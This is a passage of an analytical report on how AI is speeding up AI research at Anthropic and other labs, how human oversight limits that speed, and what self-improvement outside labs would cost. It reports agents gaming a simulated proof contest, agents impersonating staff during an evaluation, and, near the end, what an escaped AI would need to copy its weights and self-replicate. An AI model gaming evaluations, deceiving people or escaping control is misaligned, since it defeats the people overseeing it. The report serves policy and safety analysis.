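Readers can't assess most of that other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to progress faster. This motive is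 reasonable and suggests that the evidence was substantial, but it doesn't help anyone check the conclusion.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

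### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A laboratory can speed up for reasons other than automation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

Anthropic's staff disagreed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

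If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, then without it the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This calculation is rough because the causes may multiply each other's effects and Anthropic was already using some AI in the earlier period. The result is compatible with Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which reports that Anthropic said in August it thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

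The private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR also thought that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The agreement between the two organisations is reassuring, though they worked from much the same data.

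Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of progress understates AI's contribution, because AI directly speeds up only the research work, while progress also depends on chips and data. The work must therefore have sped up by far more than a factor of two, according to Linch. This part of the argument is sound. If labour and compute contribute equally, quadrupling labour alone doubles progress, and making progress 1.6 times as fast takes about 2.6 times as much effective labour. That is less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March and far less than the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but it is well within the range of the other estimates. However, Linch goes too far in attributing almost all of the acceleration to AI, since METR's own figure was a tentative 80%.

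It is harder to say whether the acceleration will continue. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of compute or ideas will soon stop it. But this finding, the most directly relevant to the future, is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

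A doubled rate also doesn't show that the feedback has become self-sustaining. Feedback too weak to sustain itself still amplifies whatever a company puts in, and Anthropic could keep adding people and chips throughout the period. To tell whether the feedback was self-sustaining, researchers would need to know how progress changed when those inputs stopped growing, or at least how much more productive each new model made the research that led to the next.

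### Checks that don't depend on a company

Public benchmark scores are a partial check on Anthropic's trend. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress on three of them had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The best explanation was that models trained to reason at length before answering began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

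This supports METR's finding of an acceleration but makes the cause harder to identify. Reasoning models came from a change in how people trained models, and such a change can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. If a company adopted the new methods while also giving its staff better coding agents, its progress would accelerate, and a graph of its scores would not be enough to separate the two causes. METR tried to separate them using interviews and internal data, so the redactions matter a great deal for the 80% figure.

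Another approach is to count discoveries. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), a METR research note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with the company figures, because writing more code doesn't raise the count unless the code leads to a discovery, and researchers don't have to rely on a company's account of itself.

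The number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and how quickly they publish, and an important result counts the same as a trivial one unless somebody weights them. The best algorithms for training frontier models are trade secrets, so they may never become public. A rise in public discoveries would therefore be good evidence that AI helps research in general, but a flat count would not rule out an acceleration inside Anthropic or OpenAI. The study also came out before AI's most striking results in mathematics, in the autumn of 2026.

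### Whether the gains are the right kind

Salvaggio argues that skill at work a program can check is weak evidence of ability in the rest of research. His objection applies here too, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where he would expect to see progress. METR itself is uncertain how closely the estimate is linked to broader real-world ability.

The company data also include open-ended work. Anthropic reported that Claude's success rate on the least clearly specified engineering problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting and confirmed a fix, a job that would normally have taken two or three days. This work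 goes well beyond tuning a program against a fixed score.

But another Claude model decided which of these sessions had succeeded, and the tasks were less open-ended than that term suggests. It is easy to check whether the crashes have stopped, but a researcher deciding whether a new approach deserves six months of work gets no such signal. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August 2026, even though every type of research activity grew.

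A better reply is Favaro and Clark's argument that AI can speed up a laboratory a good deal even if it never develops research judgement. Salvaggio could accept this and still keep his main point, which is about what AI could do alone.

Mowshowitz suggests that the public argument understates the case, because METR could use only evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish and had seen stronger evidence elsewhere. He may be right, since most METR staff on the project reached a firmer conclusion than the benchmark range of 1.1 to 2.9 would justify by itself. Outsiders can reasonably give that conclusion some weight, as they would the judgment of any careful expert who has seen confidential data. But they can't tell how much of METR's confidence comes from evidence about the speed of progress and how much from evidence about its cause.

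### Acceleration with people still in charge

These measurements all come from laboratories where people direct the work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development under supervision. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. At Google, people were still involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

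Removing these people could change the results a great deal, because failures accumulate over a long project. Suppose a project has five tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can begin. An agent that succeeds at each task 46% of the time will complete all five without help about 2% of the time. At 79%, the rate for monitoring training runs, it would complete them about 31% of the time. A person who notices each failure and restarts the task can get nearly all such projects finished, so the same agent may be very useful to a supervised team but almost useless alone.

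The calculation is too pessimistic if agents can recognise their own failures and try again, as they often can when a test gives a clear answer, but too optimistic if they mistake failures for successes and build on them. The published success rates don't separate these cases, and they are averages over tasks that people had already judged worth doing.

A company could measure how much progress depends on human supervision by giving the same goal, compute and starting model to a supervised team and to a group of agents that nobody was allowed to correct, then comparing their results after a month. None of the figures that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has published comes from such a comparison, so a doubling of progress under supervision is compatible with almost any rate of progress without it.

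## How much human oversight slows the process

A laboratory that has handed most of its research to AI still has to wait for the people who review code, choose experiments and approve large runs. How much the waiting costs depends on Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued for in 1967 when he was discussing machines with many processors. If a share *h* of the work stays at its old pace and the rest goes *k* times faster, then

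speedup of the whole = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

Suppose people keep doing 10% of the work in AI research and AI does the rest 50 times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 10 days of human work and 1.8 days of AI work, so it finishes about 8.5 times faster. If people do only 2% of the work, the project takes just under four days, which is about 25 times faster.

| Share of the work that people keep | Speedup of the whole |
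|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 3.8 |
| 10% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 14.5 |
| 2% | 25 |
| None | 50 |

Automating the last tenth of the work multiplies the speed by almost six, while automating the first half only doubles it. When people still do 10% of the work, making the AI ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 8.5 to 9.8. A company at that stage would therefore gain far more speed by removing people from the process than by improving its model. The modest effect of automation so far may be a poor guide to the effect of the final steps.

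The formula also limits how much of the old work people can still be doing. The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, so if researchers get through their work ten times faster, people can still be doing at most a tenth of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic would need a speedup of about ten to double its overall progress. Her figure, which she calls very uncertain, allows for faster progress using up the easy ideas sooner, so that the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. METR's estimates roughly imply a speedup of 2.6, which would let people keep up to 38% of the work. Each remaining human step would slow Anthropic's research considerably if the speedup were ten, but not if it were 2.6.

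### If chips set the pace

Waiting for a training run has the same effect in the formula as waiting for a person. Suppose that, of the original 100 days, people's decisions took 10, training runs took 30 and everything else took 60. If AI does everything else 50 times faster, the project takes 41.2 days. If AI also makes the decisions 50 times faster, the project takes 31.4 days. Removing the last people therefore makes the project about 30% faster, compared with almost six times faster in the earlier example.

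Anthropic expects that the pace in a fully automated laboratory would depend entirely on compute and on how quickly the AI found ways to need less of it. Economists' estimates of how well extra thinking can replace compute conflict, so nobody can yet say which of the two calculations is more accurate.

Both calculations assume that the steps happen one after another. In practice, people can review Monday's results while agents run Tuesday's experiments, and then the limit is how much people can review. If reviewers can read 200 changes a day, at most 200 can be accepted each day, however many the agents write. A company can raise that limit by hiring more reviewers, reading only a sample, or having AI read everything first. These measures don't help with a decision that all the other work has to wait for, such as which architecture the next model will use.

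### Where people already hold things up

Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that its staff and their agents were producing code faster than people could review it. Employees were also coming up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue, so choosing among them had become a constraint too. Anthropic gave no figure for the delay.

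Anthropic has partly automated the checking by having Claude review each proposed change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic tested this on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so Claude is a useful addition to human review. The test can't show whether Claude could replace human reviewers, because it left out the bugs they had caught before an incident, and nobody knows how many of those Claude would have missed.

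Anthropic's staff also correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier. The company treats this as a sign of better code, and it probably is, but corrections would also fall if people were watching less closely. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic's measure of success can't show which explanation is right, because one criterion for a successful session is that nobody had to correct it.

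The scale of the work makes close attention difficult. According to Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked the agents' actions in advance, people supervised, and no category of research that the company measured was fully autonomous. If, hypothetically, 1,000 people had shared the supervision, each would have had 30 agents and two minutes an hour for each one. In that time, a supervisor could notice that an agent had crashed but could not judge whether its experiment made sense.

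An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how quickly agents can go wrong without close human supervision. According to Frontier, researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One discovered how to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. The contest collapsed about half an hour later, before any person had read the complaints from honest agents.

Detection worked well. Several agents recognised the cheating, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. But only the organisers could act on it, and half an hour was little time for them to read it. Better monitoring would have helped only if something could also have stopped the contest or kept the agents from building on each other's results until someone had checked them. This was an isolated simulation, so it is weak evidence of how often agents in a real laboratory would behave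 this way.

### Delay and correction

Human oversight slows the process, but it can still lead to more progress because people catch errors that the process would otherwise build on.

Suppose agents working alone make 100 changes a week, of which 80 help and 20 do harm. Human reviewers can handle only 40 changes a week, but they let through just one harmful change in ten. Let each helpful change be worth one unit, and let each harmful one cost *d* units by the time somebody finds and repairs it. Then

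progress without review = 80 − 20*d*

progress with review = 32 − 0.8*d*

The agents progress at the same rate with and without review when *d*, the progress lost to each harmful change, is 2.5 units. If *d* is lower, review slows the laboratory down. If *d* is 3, the agents gain 20 units a week alone and 29.6 with review, even though the reviewers reject more than half of their work.

Now suppose the agents improve, so that 95 of their 100 changes help. The break-even cost rises to about 12. Better agents therefore make it sensible to drop review of small, reversible changes, while review of changes that could do a lot of damage remains worthwhile. (All these numbers are illustrative, and no company has published a figure for *d*.)

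The damage from a mistake depends mostly on how soon it is found. A bug that crashes a program wastes an hour. A flaw in the data for a large training run may waste months of computing, and a flaw in the evaluator can distort every later choice the system makes. Anthropic describes a worse case, in which today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers intended, and the misalignment becomes more frequent and less understood as each model builds the next. Such an error might never lower a benchmark score, so a loop that selected for high scores might not remove it.

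Review adds proportionally the least delay to the decisions where errors do the most damage. If a laboratory spends two weeks examining its plans before a three-month training run, dropping the review would save at most about 13% of the total time. Reading every line of code before every five-minute experiment would slow work far more and prevent much less damage. How much oversight slows the process therefore depends on what is reviewed. A laboratory could stop approving small experiments and keep nearly all the benefit of approving large ones, provided it could tell them apart. That can be difficult, because a small but consequential change to an evaluator can look like routine maintenance.

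### Whether competition will release the brake

Many people who worry about recursive self-improvement think that supervision slows it down and that companies will be tempted to give it up. The prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public offers some evidence for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making "closing the loop" the core of the company's business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Mowshowitz expects rapid self-improvement to go very badly, and a reader who expected otherwise might attribute more of this to the usual language of a prospectus.

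Anthropic has also withdrawn a promise to pause development. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

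The old promise was weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post explaining the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies reserved this right before competition put much pressure on them.

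Giving up a promise to pause is far from removing human oversight. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision and understanding, even if this became technically possible. The company was also considering a policy change to preserve human control. The history of the pause commitment is a reason not to treat these present intentions as permanent.

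The opposite view is that the process depends partly on supervision, so a company that withdrew it would fall behind. The tests of research agents give this view considerable support, since agents did worst where nobody told them whether a result was good enough. If people supply something the process needs, competition will push companies to keep them involved, much as it pushes chip manufacturers to keep testing their chips.

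In the Frontier article, Dion Hinchcliffe suggests evidence that would help decide between the two views. He would think self-improvement was further off if AI generated experiments ever faster but independent teams took just as long to produce reproducible improvements. He would think it much closer if each new model substantially shortened the time needed to build and independently validate its successor. That time is a better measure than the number of experiments because it includes checking.

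For the AI of late 2026, the second view seems more accurate about research direction and large training runs, and the first about routine code. The first view will probably become more accurate over time, because agents will make fewer mistakes for people to correct, and each human step will take up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the work gets faster.

Even a company that wanted to keep the right amount of oversight might give it up too soon. Its managers can see the delay every day in a queue of unread changes, but an error that a reviewer prevented leaves little trace. They also have less reason than everyone else to worry about the worst errors, because the company gets most of the benefit of being first, while a dangerous successor would harm many people outside it. This is the main argument for rules that don't depend on each company's view of its own interest.

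### Thresholds that the companies set themselves

The most detailed rules come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described levels of AI research automation at which they would take extra precautions. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold into two. The table compares these two thresholds with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*.

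| Company | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher | AI can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| OpenAI | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI research is fully automatic, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
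| Google DeepMind | AI speeds up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Some of these thresholds concern what AI can do, and others concern how fast the field moves. The difference matters because a laboratory could double its pace while people still directed everything, or automate a whole team without getting much faster. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated, and that this acceleration could itself contribute to the danger.

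Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, was still current on 2 December. Cotra sets out the policy's test for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

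In November 2026, several judgements about this test appeared within a little over a week:

- On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 5 November, METR published its view that the company's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.
- On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.
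- On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On 10 November, it told investors that the company had met it, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, though they sound contradictory, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

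The confusion comes partly from how the test works. The threshold is a doubling, METR's estimates of the acceleration fell on both sides of it, and no available measurement could have shown which side Anthropic was on. A threshold that depends on an expected doubling is even vaguer, but it leaves some time to prepare, which matters because an observed doubling shows up only after months of faster progress.

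Fast progress also makes preparation harder. AISI warns that a speed-up could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, its models advanced as much during METR's eleven-week study as they once would have in five months.

A company's response to crossing a threshold matters more than exactly when it crosses. OpenAI's 2025 framework is strict on paper, because it calls for halting further development at the second threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's old policy was similar, but since February 2026, according to Semafor, its policy has allowed more flexible responses instead of requiring an automatic stop. Flexibility is sensible when nobody can measure the threshold precisely, since an automatic stop would turn a small change in measurement method into a decision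 worth billions of dollars. It also means that meeting the threshold in November did not by itself require Anthropic to slow down.

### Laws and proposals to slow down

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid it by having a model build a successor instead of changing itself.

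The statement is voluntary, and it is unclear what its rule would forbid. In the AIDE² experiment, for example, a program accepted seven rewrites of an agent without human approval. If a person must approve every change, the experiment breaks the rule, as would a lot of harmless research. If a person only has to approve the whole run, the experiment complies, but so might a much more dangerous one, and a laboratory could approve a year of self-improvement with one signature.

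Existing laws mostly rely on the companies' own frameworks. GovAI observes that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes it harder for them to quietly ignore their own rules. But developers still write the rules and can change them if they publish their reasons.

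Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how directly they would affect self-improvement:

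| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Requiring approval before release would affect the self-improvement loop only indirectly, because a company can use a model to build the next one without ever releasing it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to slowing self-improvement by law, because its evaluators could see unreleased models and its limits would apply to the speed of progress. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. At the rate METR estimated, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in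 nearly three years.

Lawmakers would also need to know what is happening inside the laboratories. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let a few elected officials see the evidence missing from METR's public report without necessarily revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

The companies say they would accept a slower pace under certain conditions. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and expects that it would do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A pause by one company could begin immediately, but Anthropic thinks it would mostly change who was in the lead.

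A joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each would also need to check that the others had stopped, which is probably the hardest part. Anthropic notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the equipment has many other uses, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems for other technologies, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but these took decades.

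Nobody can meet these conditions yet, so Anthropic's offer requires no sacrifice from it for now. That would change if the company's promised work on verification succeeded. The size of the sacrifice would depend on how much human supervision slows the work, which also determines how tempting it is to remove that supervision. If people are the main source of delay, a laboratory that broke an agreement to keep them in charge could move several times faster than its rivals. If compute is the main constraint, the laboratory might move 30% faster, and an agreement would be much easier to sustain.

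Verifying that people are still in charge would be harder than verifying a pause. An inspector who finds thousands of chips running a training job knows that the laboratory has not paused. But careful and careless approvals leave the same record, so an inspector would have to find out whether the person who approved a change understood it and could realistically have refused.

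## Self-improvement outside a supervised laboratory

An agreement to keep people in charge would bind only the laboratories that signed it, not a small group with a downloaded model or an AI acting without anyone's permission. Either would need much the same things as a laboratory: weights it can change, computing power for experiments and training, data, evaluators that work, and time. How much of each depends mostly on the kind of improvement it attempts.

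### What each kind of improvement costs

Rewriting a harness is the cheapest kind of self-improvement because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A group can do it with paid access to somebody else's model, and nearly all the money goes on testing. The limit for testing one AIDE² agent on three outside benchmarks was $875, so a loop that spent that much on each of 100 versions would cost $87,500. Srikanth and colleagues observe that automating this work shifts part of the bottleneck from engineers' effort to compute, which favours a group with some money and no experts.

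Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) requires access to the weights, so a group outside a laboratory would normally start from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that gives a rough idea of the cost:

cost = *F* / (*P* × *u* × 3600) × price of a chip for an hour

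Here *F* is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, *P* is a chip's peak number of operations per second, and *u* is the share of that peak it achieves in practice. They assume a common chip that can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, achieves 15–35% of that in ordinary training, and costs $1.50 to $3 an hour.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens can be enough to pass on the abilities of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to another model. For a model with 32 billion weights, *F* is about 7.7 × 10²⁰, and the run costs $900 to $4,300 and takes eight chips three to eight days. This covers one successful run on already prepared data. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts and the chips reach a smaller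 share of their peak speed.

The best open-weight models are also much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per weight, holding them takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary training with AdamW also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. In a common set-up, this brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, which requires 560 chips. Renting those would cost $20,000 to $40,000 a day at the same prices. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need far fewer chips, but they change the model less.

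Training a successor from scratch is far more expensive. Denain and Wu compared the spending of OpenAI with that of two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their accounts when they sold shares to the public:

| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
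| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two smaller companies therefore each spent very roughly $30 million on final runs for all the models they released in about a year. The estimates have wide error bars, and Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns. Even so, $30 million is thousands of times the cost of the fine-tuning run above, and neither company was at the frontier. Frontier companies spend far more. Epoch AI cites reporting that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers.

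A small group can't make up for having few chips by training for longer. At $2.25 per chip-hour, a $30 million run takes about 13 million chip-hours, so 64 chips would need 24 years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, partly because someone who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. Finishing in nine months would take about 2,000 chips.

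### Downloadable models and falling prices

The models such a group can start from are improving quickly, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025.

Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, between January and May 2026. If tripling training efficiency adds about seven points, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, eight points is equivalent to about 3.5 times as much training compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private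 ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures leave out models that laboratories have not released.

A lag of a few months gives little protection if the risk depends on an absolute level of ability. If a future model could run a research programme by itself and the present pattern held, anyone could download a model about as good within a year. Laboratories would have until then to find out what goes wrong. But the pattern may not hold, because companies could stop releasing their weights. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has moved away from them, although it has said it plans to release open versions of its next models eventually.

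The cost of using a model of given ability is also falling. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that this is a decline in prices, which also reflects competition between sellers. It estimates that the compute cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

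The 13-fold figure doesn't apply to training. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training algorithms improve about threefold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold. At those rates, training a given model gets 4.5 times cheaper each year, so today's $30 million run would cost about $1.5 million in two years. A small company could afford that, but its model would only match one from two years earlier. Keeping up with the best models gets more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of running frontier models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and reason for longer.

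Falling prices make it steadily easier to repeat what the laboratories have done, but they help much less with going beyond that work, which would require a group to do its own research.

### What stays inside the laboratories

Most of the research compute in the table went to work other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. This could help a small group, which could skip most of the experiments if it already knew which ideas worked. If so, companies behind the frontier would probably spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than companies at the frontier do. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

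Epoch AI's Anson Ho examined how a developer with a tenth of the leading laboratories' compute might keep up with them. It could discover better methods, but testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and the richer laboratories have excellent researchers too. It could also copy their methods, which usually leak within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the smaller developer would still have to work out the details and train a model, while the leaders continued to advance.

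Ho found distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, the most promising approach. One 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94.3% on a mathematics test and 62.1% on a graduate-level science test, compared with R1's 97.3% and 71.5%. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

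Distillation also requires a better model to learn from, so it can help a weaker model catch up but can't improve the strongest one. Once a model has caught up, it has to learn from its own output again, and in most experiments on this, the gains levelled off within a few rounds.

Anyone can use a Python interpreter or a proof checker as an evaluator, and public benchmarks are free. But benchmarks become less reliable the more a loop selects on them, and a small group has no private tests to replace them. It also lacks production-scale models, which Anthropic needed to find out that its agents' 97% score did not carry over. Data is easier to get for fine-tuning than for pretraining. Recent open-weight models have trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022.

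Large amounts of compute are also hard to obtain secretly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, five laboratories made up the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. Outsiders can estimate the capacity of individual sites, as Epoch AI did when it put a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A laboratory could hide a forbidden training run among its permitted ones, but anyone else who needed thousands of chips for months would have to rent them from a supplier who would want to know who was paying. Renting eight chips attracts no such attention, so visibility restricts pretraining but hardly affects fine-tuning or harness rewriting.

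Small experiments are therefore the part of the research that an outside group could do most easily. Karpathy's autoresearch runs on one chip, and choosing experiments better might make a small budget go further, though estimates conflict on how far thinking can replace compute. The group would probably end up with a system that improves its harness, and perhaps its skill at a few checkable tasks, but then needs a better model from somebody else or a great deal of money to improve further.

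### An AI that acts without permission

In addition, an AI acting for itself usually can't change its own weights. A closed model's weights are stored on its developer's servers, and an agent running on the model has no more access to them than a customer does. It would have to copy them off the servers or work on a different model that it can download.

The AI would then have to pay for computing hardware. Renting 35 chips, the minimum for a model the size of Kimi K3, costs between $38,000 and $76,000 a month. The chips could run many copies of the AI at once, which might earn money, but it would need the chips before it could earn anything with them.

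RepliBench, a benchmark AISI published in April 2025, tests the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up on new computers and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 when AISI used the hardest version of each task. Models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably. AISI concluded that none of them was a credible threat. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It still thought an attempt at self-replication would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions,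 and it had seen no model try spontaneously.

These tests ran in simplified environments, and a model that succeeds at separate tasks might not be able to do them in sequence while people try to stop it. But the models tested are now old. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. In the same month, agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. Although neither case involved self-replication, they make it less safe to assume that the barriers of 2025 still hold.

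However, an AI that can copy itself can't necessarily improve itself. A thousand copies can do more work than one, but each is only as capable as the original. An AI that had to keep moving to avoid detection would also struggle to keep control of a large cluster for a nine-month run. If an escaped AI improved itself at all, it would probably start with its harness.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

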